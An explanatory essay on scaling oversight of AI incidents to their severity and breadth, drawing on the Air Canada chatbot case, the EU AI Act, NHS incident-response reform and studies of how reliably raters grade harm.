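# Proportionate governance for AI incidents: matching oversight to severity and breadth

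## What does it mean to scale oversight to an incident?

Proportionate governance of AI incidents is the view that a failure should receive more oversight the more badly it harms people and the further the harm spreads. Oversight can mean a fix by the company that runs the system, an order from a national regulator, or joint action by several governments. On this view, wrong advice about refunds should receive more oversight when it comes from a model that answers millions of people than when an assistant on one shop's website gives it to a customer.

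In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This contradicted the airline's own policy page, and Air Canada refused the claim. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt CA$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case illustrates this kind of error but doesn't prove that a language model produced it.

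The larger version comes from a lab test. *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes how the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to each of six AI tools in September 2025. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly answered that passengers always get a full refund for cancelled or delayed flights. From a separate survey, Which? estimated that more than 25 million people in the UK search the web with AI tools, but that figure covers every such tool, and Copilot's share is unknown.

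In Moffatt's case, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update it. A tribunal member then made the airline pay. That response is roughly enough for one customer, but it would not be enough if Copilot's answer began to cost passengers money across a whole country. No single airline could correct a fault in Microsoft's product, and a small-claims tribunal would hear one passenger's case at a time, with nobody responsible for finding out how many others were affected.

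### Incidents and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The main disagreement is over whether an event has to cause harm to count as one.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, to critical infrastructure, to human or other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is a "hazard".

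The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, uses a broader definition that covers both alleged harm and "near harm" (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). To count as near harm, the system must have helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have broken the chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard stopped it.

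Moffatt's loss is an incident under either definition. The OECD would class Copilot's wrong answer as at most a hazard, since a passenger could plausibly act on it. The database's editors would normally file it as an "issue", their word for a danger without a qualifying event, because nobody in the test relied on the answer. A fault in a widely used product may therefore not count as an incident when it is discovered, even though one traveller's loss of CA$650.88 does.

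An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Unlike an incident, a near miss has no victims whose losses someone can assess, so a rule based only on harm done would require no response to it, however close it came. Anyone who wants to oversee near misses therefore has to judge them by the harm that would probably have followed. Laws that require companies to report AI failures mostly avoid the general term "incident" and define narrower categories of serious harm.

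### Severity and breadth

*Severity* is how badly an incident harms those it affects, and *breadth* is how many people, organisations, systems or countries it affects. Perset and Aranda, who drew on more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, also list severity separately from the type of entity harmed and from geographic scale, which ranges from a single entity to the whole world.

Either severity or breadth can be large while the other is small. News stories from 2024 to 2026 reported the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in AI chatbots, and families' lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses these cases as background to its main case study. If the allegations are right, each death is the gravest kind of harm to one person and one family.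 By contrast, if Copilot's refund error had led a million passengers to spend five dollars each on hopeless claims, the total loss would be five million dollars, but no single passenger would have suffered much.

Breadth also differs from the number of people who use a product. Mengesha and colleagues call the opportunity for harm "exposure" and estimate it separately from harm, because a rising count of harms may mean that a system has become more dangerous or only that more people use it. The 25 million people in the UK who use AI search are a loose measure of exposure. The breadth of the refund fault would be the number who acted on the answer and were worse off for it, which could be a tiny fraction of those users.

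Somebody also has to decide what counts as one incident. If a model gives the same wrong answer to ten thousand people, that could be one broad incident or ten thousand narrow ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this question as unsolved, both for harm that one model spreads over many people and for harm spread over many separate deployments of it. If each person complains to a different airline or shop, each complaint looks like a small matter for local staff, and the breadth becomes visible only once someone groups the complaints by cause. The OECD definition allows such grouping because it covers a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

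### Who responds, and with what

An *oversight layer* is a body or team with its own powers over an incident. The operator, which runs the system in its own service, can switch a chatbot off or correct its text. The developer can change the underlying model. A regulator can demand records or order a correction, and an international body can coordinate regulators whose powers stop at their borders. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the people who oversee a single system, such as a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report or a designer who monitors a model for drift and eventually retrains it. In the wider sense, those people would all belong to the operator's or the developer's layer.

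*Baseline oversight* is the logging, monitoring and local response that run all the time. *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reports one commenter's similar proposal for regulating systems. Under this "baseline plus" approach, every model and application would meet some standard of assurance, and the riskier ones would have additional obligations. For incidents, oversight is added to the baseline when an event calls for it.

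That addition is a *tier*, a declared level of response that brings in set oversight layers and actions. For the shop's assistant, baseline oversight may be enough. An employee spots the complaint, corrects the text and refunds the customer. For the mass-market model, a tier might bring in the developer's incident team and a consumer regulator, and a higher tier might add regulators from other countries where passengers had lost money. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes a similar idea from pandemic response, in which different phases activate different layers of intervention. Its phases follow a type of incident as it emerges and comes under control, whereas a tier applies to a particular event.

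The scheme depends on the baseline being in place, and the evidence for that is discouraging. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, coded 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court proceedings revealed the other 456. Internal monitoring probably detects a higher share of all failures, including those that never become public, since a fault that a company catches and quietly repairs seldom ends up in a public database.

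### Classing systems and classing incidents

In AI governance, proportionality can mean sorting systems before anyone uses them or sorting events after they happen.

The EU AI Act is the best-known example of sorting AI systems by risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe three classes. The Act bans systems whose risk is unacceptable, imposes mandatory requirements on high-risk systems, and leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated. Many accounts add a fourth class, "limited risk", which Gasiola and colleagues omit because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but in practice a system's class depends largely on its intended use. A tool that helps judges interpret the law is on the high-risk list before it has made any mistakes,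 though its provider can remove it by showing that it poses no significant risk in its specific application. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Their new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

Once an incident has occurred, there is no need to estimate the probability of the harm already done. Oversight should depend on how severe that harm is, how many people it has reached, and how much more will follow if nobody intervenes. None of this can be determined from a risk class that legislators chose years earlier for a whole category of uses.

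A system in a low class can therefore have a grave incident. A general chat assistant that wasn't built for any use on the high-risk list usually falls outside the high-risk class, yet some of the suicide lawsuits involve such assistants. (The underlying model may carry its own duties, because the Act regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains.) A high-risk system can also have a trivial incident. For example, the judges' research tool might invent a citation that a clerk notices after the draft has gone to the parties, and the court might send out a corrected version the same afternoon.

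A system's risk class still matters after an incident because it affects what responders will find. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after release and manage their risks continuously. The Act requires nothing similar for minimal-risk systems and only encourages voluntary codes. Investigators of a grave incident in a low-risk system may therefore have the fewest records when they need them most.

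The word "tiered" can be confusing because tiers may rank either systems or incidents. NTIA endorses a "tiered approach" and Mumtaz and colleagues propose their own tiering scheme, and both rank systems by risk. Readers who see the word elsewhere may need to check which one the author is ranking.

### The legal test of proportionality

In EU law proportionality is also a binding principle, with a more exact content than "the response should fit the problem". Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out its three parts:

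- Is the measure suitable? It must pursue an aim in line with the law behind it, do so consistently and systematically, and reach some minimum level of effectiveness.
- Is it necessary? There must be no less restrictive way to achieve the same effect.
- Is it balanced? Its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Mougan and colleagues apply the test to the safety evaluations that a regulator may demand from a model's developer. The same questions fit a more serious decision, such as whether to order a developer to suspend a model that is giving wrong refund advice across a country. Withdrawing a system seems fairly common. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of their 480 incidents, mostly after the harm. The figure is rough because they relied on an automated keyword search.

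Suspension would be suitable up to a point, because it would stop new wrong answers from the developer's own service. But it would not help passengers who had already paid for tickets, and it would not affect copies running on other people's computers if the developer had published the model for download. It could also be inconsistent. In the Which? test, Meta's assistant got both the timings and the amounts of flight-delay compensation wrong, so a regulator that suspended one company's model and ignored its rival's would need to justify the difference.

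The order would be more likely to fail the necessity test than any other, because the developer could instead block questions about refunds and send users to the airline's published terms. If the block stopped as many wrong answers as a suspension would, the suspension would be unlawful. If it let many through, it would be less effective than a suspension, and the regulator would have to ask whether the extra protection justified the extra burden.

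Some invented figures illustrate the balancing question. Suppose the model serves ten million people a day, and 2,000 of them act on its wrong advice and lose 50 dollars each. Suspending it for a day prevents 100,000 dollars of losses, or one cent per user. Anyone who values a day's use of the model at more than a cent is worse off, so the suspension order looks badly out of balance.

If the number of users doubled and the error rate stayed the same, the prevented losses would double, but so would the number of people who lose the service, so the prevented loss per user would still be one cent. Breadth alone therefore does little to justify suspending a whole model. It does far more to justify measures whose burden hardly depends on the number of users, such as an investigation or a repair to the refund answers, because their benefit grows with every additional user. Greater severity strengthens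 the case for suspension because it raises the loss to each person affected. If the model were encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves, that loss would be so much greater that suspension could pass the balancing test with far fewer than 2,000 victims, provided that no narrower fix worked as well.

A regulator will rarely have figures this clean. Mougan and colleagues say that the balance should reflect the latest risk estimate and how much confidence it deserves, and that regulators have some discretion where the assessment is complex. The word "clearly" in the third question gives them more discretion. But the test, as Mougan and colleagues describe it, applies to measures an authority takes, so it protects developers from an excessive response much better than it protects the public from inaction.

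## Why should oversight grow with the severity and breadth of a failure?

Two arguments support matching oversight to harm. Investigators have limited time, so the time they spend on trivial failures leaves less for grave ones. And whoever decides how to respond to a failure should be accountable to everyone it hurts, so a failure that hurts people beyond a company's own customers needs a body that is accountable to those people too.

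### Scarce attention

Suppose a regulator learns of 1,000 AI incidents in a year, and a full investigation takes 200 staff hours. Investigating every incident fully would take 200,000 hours, which is about 125 people working full time. The regulator could instead match its effort to the harm:

| Incidents | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 950 | 4 | 3,800 |
| Moderate | 45 | 40 | 1,800 |
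| Grave | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 6,600 |

About four people could do this work. More than half of their time would still go to minor incidents because there are so many.

Few regulators could hire 125 investigators, so in practice the alternative to grading is to divide the same four people's time evenly among all incidents. Each incident would get 6.6 hours. That would add 2.6 hours to each minor incident, where extra time is hardly needed, and take more than 190 hours from each grave one.

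The saving depends on sorting incidents correctly. If staff file a grave incident as minor, it gets 4 hours instead of 200, and the regulator's accounts record the 196-hour difference as a saving.

Better tools could weaken the argument. If software did nine-tenths of the work, fully investigating every incident would take 20,000 staff hours, which a large regulator might manage. So far, though, automation has also added work. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI companies' automated monitors produce large numbers of alerts that people must check, and they expect that catching incidents without overloading staff will get harder as systems grow.

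The table also rests on the assumption that an extra hour of investigation is more valuable when the harm is more severe. That is often true, but the value of an hour depends on how much future harm it prevents. If investigators already know why a type of severe accident keeps happening, another 200 hours on the next case may not prevent any further harm.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The second argument comes from economists who study which level of government should do what. Mancur Olson named one answer in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). As Lars Feld explains in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the principle is that the government that runs and pays for a policy should cover the same area that benefits from it. For example, a town that builds a flood barrier will tend to ignore the benefit to the next town downstream, and may build the barrier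 too low.

A company that decides whether to repair an AI system is in the same position as the town. Suppose a fault in a tenant-screening model will cost people a million dollars in total, and the repair costs 300,000. Everyone together would gain 700,000 from the repair. But the company compares the cost with only the part of the harm that comes back to it through refunds, damages and lost sales. If half comes back, the company saves 500,000 by repairing the fault, so it does. If a fifth comes back, it saves only 200,000 and has no financial reason to act. In general, a company that cares only about money makes the repair when

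*s* × *H* > *C*

where *H* is the total harm, *s* is the share that the company bears and *C* is the cost of the repair. Here the company stops repairing once its share falls below 30%.

Customers keep *s*, the share of the harm that a company bears, high because they can complain, cancel or sue. A rental applicant rejected because of a screening model has bought nothing from the company that made it, and may never learn which model was involved. As more of the harm falls on such people, *s* drops. Liability law and bad publicity raise it again, but only if someone traces the harm to its source. Very severe harm also lowers *s*, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a fault does $10 billion of damage and the company is worth $1 billion, *s* can't exceed a tenth, even with perfect courts.

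By this argument, the case for more oversight depends on whether the harm crosses a boundary beyond which the current decision-maker has no duties or nothing to lose, not on how many people are harmed. The boundary might lie between customers and strangers, or between one country and the next. A fault that hurts a million paying customers may leave *s* high, while one that kills a single bystander may leave it low. Another layer of oversight is useful when it covers people on both sides of the boundary.

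Patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) often pass through several organisations, and a failure may involve all of them. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* (2025), a report by HSSIB, the national body that investigates patient safety, describes how staff rarely carried out joint investigations because they were so hard to coordinate. Organisations tended to examine their own part of the patient's journey and miss causes that lay between them. Regional boards are meant to coordinate joint investigations but often lacked the staff or skills. On the few occasions when a board did take charge, organisations learned more. HSSIB interviewed only its own investigators and teachers, so this is a second-hand account of what hospital staff told them. It suggests that giving a body responsibility for failures across organisations is of little use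 unless it also has the people to coordinate the investigations.

The same economics supports handling small failures locally. Under Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem (*Fiscal Federalism*, 1972), people are at least as well off when each locality chooses its own level of a service as when everyone gets the same level, because local choices can fit local wants. This holds if a local government can supply the service as cheaply as a central one and the service doesn't affect outsiders. A national regulator therefore has no reason to step in when a shop's AI assistant gives a wrong answer that hurts only that shop's customers.

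Correcting an AI failure at its source often takes less work than correcting it everywhere it appears. If 5,000 shops use assistants built on the same faulty model, the shops would have to make 5,000 separate corrections, while the developer might need to make only one. That is a reason to involve the developer even when the harm at each shop doesn't spread beyond it.

EU law has a related principle, subsidiarity. Outside the areas reserved to it alone, the Union may act only if member states can't sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the proposed action. Applied to incidents, subsidiarity would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to escalate, so a regulator would have to show what it could do that the operator and developer couldn't. That seems a sensible default for a slow incident, but much less so for one that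 is spreading while the regulator makes its case.

### Escalating for harm or for defiance

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed the enforcement pyramid, a well-known model in which regulators escalate based on whether a company cooperates, not on how much harm it caused. Regulators begin at the wide base with persuasion. If the company won't cooperate, they move up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking its licence. When the company begins to comply, they move back down.

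Suppose one company's medical chatbot contributes to a patient's death, and the company reports the death within an hour, withdraws the product and opens its records. Another company's shop chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, and that company ignores three letters from the regulator. Under the pyramid, the first company stays at the base and the second moves up, because only the first cooperated. If oversight grows with harm instead, the first gets a long investigation and the second gets almost no attention.

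Both results seem right, because the pyramid governs punishment, while the tiers govern how much attention an incident gets and how far oversight extends. A regulator can use the harm to decide how many hours and which oversight layers an incident needs, and use the company's conduct to decide how severely to punish it. If only defiance triggered escalation, nobody would look closely at the death. If penalties rose automatically with harm, the chatbot's maker would have had a reason to keep quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns that the prospect of fines can deter companies from making voluntary reports.

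### Small events, and what the NHS changed

How much harm a fault does depends partly on luck. The same mistake by an AI agent might delete a test file at one company and a hospital's patient records at another. A rule that sends investigators wherever the harm is greatest will often send them to the unlucky cases and overlook those among the 950 minor ones whose lessons could have prevented the next disaster. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, health workers in Australia and other countries were concerned that in-depth reviews of serious harm took up most of the resources for patient safety and left little for near misses and prevention.

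The NHS graded incidents by harm for more than a decade, then largely stopped using harm to choose what to investigate. Its Serious Incident Framework appeared in 2010 and was revised in 2015. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as partly a response to complaints that incident reporting had become an "industry" that collected too much and did too little. Because attention was scarce, the framework was meant to reserve the most intensive work for the cases that deserved it. Hospitals had to investigate any incident above a national threshold, which mostly meant unexpected or avoidable death, injury or abuse. They had 72 hours to decide whether an incident qualified, and usually 60 working days to finish the report.

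For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. One trust had reported 44 pressure ulcers as serious incidents in a single year. Each needed its own report, and the same five or six causes kept recurring. An interviewee at another trust thought staff had sometimes missed subtler signs, such as a sudden rise in falls on one ward. Several interviewees said that closing an investigation on time mattered more than what it found. Mesinioti and colleagues argue that the severity of an outcome is a poor guide to how safe the underlying system is.

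*The future of NHS patient safety investigation* (2018), published by NHS Improvement, then a national NHS body, had given much the same reasons for a change. Investigating similar incidents repeatedly tired investigators, who then copied recommendations from earlier reports. The threshold also didn't work well as a filter. In a third of the serious-incident reports it examined, the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, found no clear evidence that the incident had met the criteria. NHS Improvement doubted that there would be much more money for investigations, so it proposed doing fewer of them and doing them well.

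NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, published in August 2022, abolishes the category of "Serious Incident" and its threshold. The framework it replaced ended in 2023. Hospitals now plan their effort around what they can still learn, and NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) explains how. Staff should study a type of incident if they don't understand why it happens and little work is under way to prevent it. If they already understand it well, they should spend the time on prevention.

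Under this rule, the forty-fourth pressure ulcer might get no investigation. Staff would still have to record it and talk to the patient and family, and the hospital and its regional board would have to be satisfied with how the hospital was managing the risk. Hospitals can also use methods lighter than a full investigation. In a "swarm huddle", staff gather at the scene as soon as possible to work out what happened. In an "after action review", they compare what they expected with what occurred and discuss what they can learn from the difference.

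In the NHS, "proportionate" used to mean proportionate to the harm. It now mostly means proportionate to the possible learning, but a death that was more likely than not due to problems in care still requires a full investigation.

The early results are mixed. In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) studied one large mental health trust before and after the change. The trust completed 28 investigation reports in the year before and seven in a later year under the new framework. Challinor and colleagues compared those seven with seven randomly chosen old reports. On a scale from 0 to 2, average quality rose from 1.09 to 1.73, and the score for involving patients, families and staff rose from 0.86 to 2. The sample is tiny, and the scoring tool was built for the new style of investigation, which put the old reports at a disadvantage.

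The recommendations didn't get stronger. In the new reports, 89% were of the weakest kind, such as training, reminders and policy updates, compared with 82% in the old ones. Surprisingly, all seven new investigations concerned deaths (two were homicides), while the old sample included a medication error and an act of aggression. In this trust, at least, dropping the harm threshold seems to have led investigators to examine only the gravest harm. The rule on deaths due to poor care may partly explain this.

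Nobody has yet shown that the reform makes patients safer. A national study of it began in 2022, and THIS Institute's *Evaluating the patient safety incident response framework* lists the work as still in progress. HSSIB found that staff liked the move away from blaming individuals. But the reform came with no central funding, and HSSIB also found that some organisations had built dedicated safety teams while others had investigators working in their own time.

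The NHS experience is good evidence against using harm alone to decide what to investigate, but much weaker evidence against using harm to decide how to respond. A hospital that knows why pressure ulcers form must still treat the patient who has one. Likewise, if a familiar AI fault is costing thousands of people money, they need warnings, a repair and refunds, even if nobody would learn anything from an investigation. By contrast, an unusual near miss may need a long investigation but no emergency response.

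A scheme that grades by harm can therefore survive this objection if it lets investigators learn from minor incidents and near misses. The table gives each minor incident 4 hours, during which someone would notice if it was strange. Investigators then need permission to spend 200 hours on it. They can also rate a near miss by the worst outcome it could credibly have had. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but according to Sidhu and colleagues no widely adopted system does this for AI, so many of the most informative small events will never reach an investigator.

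### One person gravely harmed

A family whose child has died is wronged just as much when no other family is affected. If a scheme multiplied severity by breadth, enough small losses could always outrank a single death, which many people would find unacceptable. A rule that based oversight on how much investigators could learn would have the same problem, because they may learn nothing new from the tenth death of a certain kind, but the tenth family still wants to know what happened.

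English coroners, who hold inquests into unexplained deaths, have made this complaint about the new NHS framework. *Managing Coroner's expectations in the PSIRF era*, by the law firm Weightmans, describes a coroner who criticised a trust for producing no detailed report under the framework on any of three deaths, and who called its shorter reviews "at best, poor" and "at worst, defensive". *Patient Safety Incidence Response Framework*, by the law firm Bevan Brittan, quotes East London's senior coroner, who feared further deaths after a trust failed to identify a case as worth investigating. These cases may not be typical. Browne Jacobson's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* covers nine such coroners' reports and finds failures in incident reporting in three of them, all written by one coroner about one trust.

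NHS England replied in *PSIRF and coronial processes* that PSIRF reviews and coroners' investigations have different purposes. The reviews look for weaknesses in the system and deliberately leave out blame and cause of death. A coroner has a legal duty to establish how a particular person died, and may have to find that evidence elsewhere. This division is fair if the other process exists and has the power to get answers. In practice, the two are hard to keep separate. HSSIB heard that hospitals often felt pressure to investigate because a coroner wanted a report, even when the incident wasn't one of their own priorities.

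The objection is right about severity, and a graded scheme can accommodate it by making grave harm to one person enough for a full investigation. In the invented example, each of the five grave incidents gets 200 hours whether it hurt one person or a thousand. Breadth then affects who else joins the investigation. The family of someone who died after confiding in a chatbot needs an investigator who can obtain the company's records and explain them, but not necessarily the involvement of several governments.

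If there were 50 grave incidents a year instead of 5, investigating the extra 45 would take 9,000 hours, more than the regulator's whole graded budget. A regulator that promises every family in these cases a full investigation has to plan for that workload, or it will end up copying old recommendations into new reports, as the NHS did.

### Danger before any failure

Past harm is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs ten billion dollars. The expected loss is 100 million dollars a year, which would justify a great deal of oversight. Yet the system has a 90% chance of running for ten years without an accident. If oversight grew only with harm done, the system would probably get none beyond the baseline for a decade. An investigation after an accident could not undo any deaths, and the system's maker might be unable to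 pay for the damage.

This would be a decisive objection to a policy of only waiting for incidents. But oversight that responds to incidents can be added to licences, tests and limits on use, and for the most dangerous systems it should be. Neither can replace the other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives two reasons why checks before release will miss things. One comes from normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. The other is that a general-purpose model can show new abilities after release, or people can use it in ways that no auditor thought to test.

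Investigating incidents and examining new systems before release compete for the same staff. A regulator with four investigators can't spend 6,600 hours on incidents and also examine new systems. Where one failure could do irreversible harm, that time is probably better spent before release. Where failures are frequent, modest and easy to reverse, as with a shop's AI assistant, the regulator can learn what is wrong from incidents without much harm, and heavy checks before release would mostly be wasted.

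### Failures too fast to escalate

Passing an incident up through several layers takes time, and in some incidents the harm can spread quickly during the delay. Suppose an AI agent's fault has harmed 10 people and the number doubles every hour. The operator, the developer and the regulator each take four hours in turn to examine it, and only the regulator orders a stop. By then, 12 hours in, the fault has harmed 40,960 people. If the operator had switched the agent off after one hour, it would have harmed 20. The old NHS framework allowed 72 hours just to classify an incident, which may suit a fall on a ward but would be far too long here.

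Graded oversight still allows a fast-moving incident to go straight to a high tier, with the operator, the developer and the regulator all learning of it at once. The operator can act first, even if the regulator has wider reach, because it can usually stop its own system sooner than anyone else. The regulator can spend the following days working out who was harmed and whether the system should return to use.

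The operator is closest to the system and can stop it fastest, but may have the weakest reason to do so. If most of the harm falls on strangers, switching off a profitable system costs the operator money and saves it very little. Protecting those strangers is a reason to give the decision to a body further from the system, but that body would act more slowly. A regulator can ease this conflict by setting the conditions for a stop in advance and penalising operators who ignore them, so that nobody has to argue about whose interests count while the harm is doubling.

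Some failures will be over before anyone can react. An agent with access to a company's bank account could make thousands of wrong payments in a few seconds. The only oversight that helps then is a limit someone set beforehand, such as a cap on how much the agent can pay out per minute without a person's approval.

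## How are severity and breadth measured?

The imaginary regulator spent 200 hours on each grave incident and 4 on each minor one, so how its staff classify an incident greatly affects how much time it gets. They need a scale that different people would apply in the same way, and a rule for incidents that are severe but narrow, or broad but mild.

### The MIT scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades the events in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists the tracker's 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The levels are also a later addition, since CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* left severity and spread to future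 versions of its framework.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, published definitions of the levels in the original ten categories for a survey of experts. Three of them run as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
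| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

These levels mix severity with breadth. For privacy, Minor and Substantial differ only in the number of people affected. For money, only the total counts, regardless of who bears it. The CA$650.88 that Moffatt lost through Air Canada's chatbot is Negligible. In the hypothetical case where wrong answers from Microsoft's Copilot cost a million passengers five dollars each, the total would be Substantial. One chatbot user's death and a disaster that killed 99 people are also Substantial.

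A regulator that used this scale for severity and added a separate score for breadth would therefore count breadth twice. If it reserved full investigations for Severe incidents, a single death would never qualify for one under physical harm. A scale for choosing an oversight tier would work better if it graded the harm to the worst-affected person and counted the people affected separately.

A language model assigns the ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original two-step process, in which the model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. It then rates their severity in a second request that includes only that list, because commentary in the news reports had contributed to wrong ratings. In spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents.

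### How far raters agree

An error rate of 20% means little unless people agree on the ratings. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated each of 10 incidents in 10 harm categories, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.31.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, gives the formula:

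κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower a score drastically. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, pairs of doctors agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 91.9% of cases, so one answer must have been far more common than the other. The doctors' agreement was only about one percentage point above the level expected by chance, out of a possible eight.

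The weighted version suits ordered levels because it penalizes a gap of three levels much more than a gap of one. The MIT reviewers' 0.31 was only "fair" by a common convention, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

After rating separately, the reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus. Several language models matched that consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, and MIT concluded that automated classification can approach the reliability of experts. The comparison probably favors the models, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual reviewers' quirks and so should be easier to match than another reviewer's ratings. The sample was also very small, and the current scale has three more categories than were tested in the pilot.

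Models may have a clearer advantage over people in consistency. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its own classifications 94% of the time, averaged over severity and four other schemes. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 59 users of a standard severity score for software flaws to rescore flaws they had scored nine months earlier, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one counts ratings and the other counts people. A model can also be consistent by repeating the same mistake.

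The MIT reviewers worked from news reports, which often leave out important facts. Medical studies are a better test of how much raters still disagree when they have the facts. Anatchkova, Harik and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, trained nine doctors, nurses and pharmacists to use a five-level harm scale, then had them all rate the same 400 case descriptions. Kappa was 0.51, and the raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. In Stone, Jiang and colleagues' *Development and Interrater Agreement of a Novel Classification System* (2023), four physicians graded 174 adverse events and near misses on three scales, and kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.47.

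Raters seem to agree less when they are less prepared. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 nurses to rate the harm in nine short scenarios and found agreement with a kappa of 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% of the nurses chose moderate harm, 23% chose severe harm and 36% chose the top category, which covers errors that may have contributed to a death. Nearly all the nurses had received patient-safety training, but Lee and colleagues suspect that it taught them too little about grading harm.

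Raters may also disagree about whether the system caused the harm. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 trained physicians whether medical care had caused 319 poor outcomes among 216 patients. One physician blamed care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. The 30 physicians did not unanimously blame care in any case. Raters are unlikely to find it easier to judge whether an AI system contributed to a suicide or a lost job.

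Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, estimated that a single rater would put about 5% of reviews for severe harm in the wrong category, and that reliability improved greatly with a second rater. A regulator with four investigators can't rate all 1,000 incidents twice, but it could do so for those near the boundary of a higher tier, where a difference of one level would change the response.

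Raters often rank harms in the same order even when they disagree about how severe each one is. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models harm disabled people, agreement on severity was only moderate, and the four raters' median harmfulness scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. A ranking is enough for a regulator to decide which of two incidents to investigate first, but a trigger set at level 4 requires raters to agree on the scores themselves, because a harsh rater would set it off far more often than a lenient one.

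### Counting instead of judging

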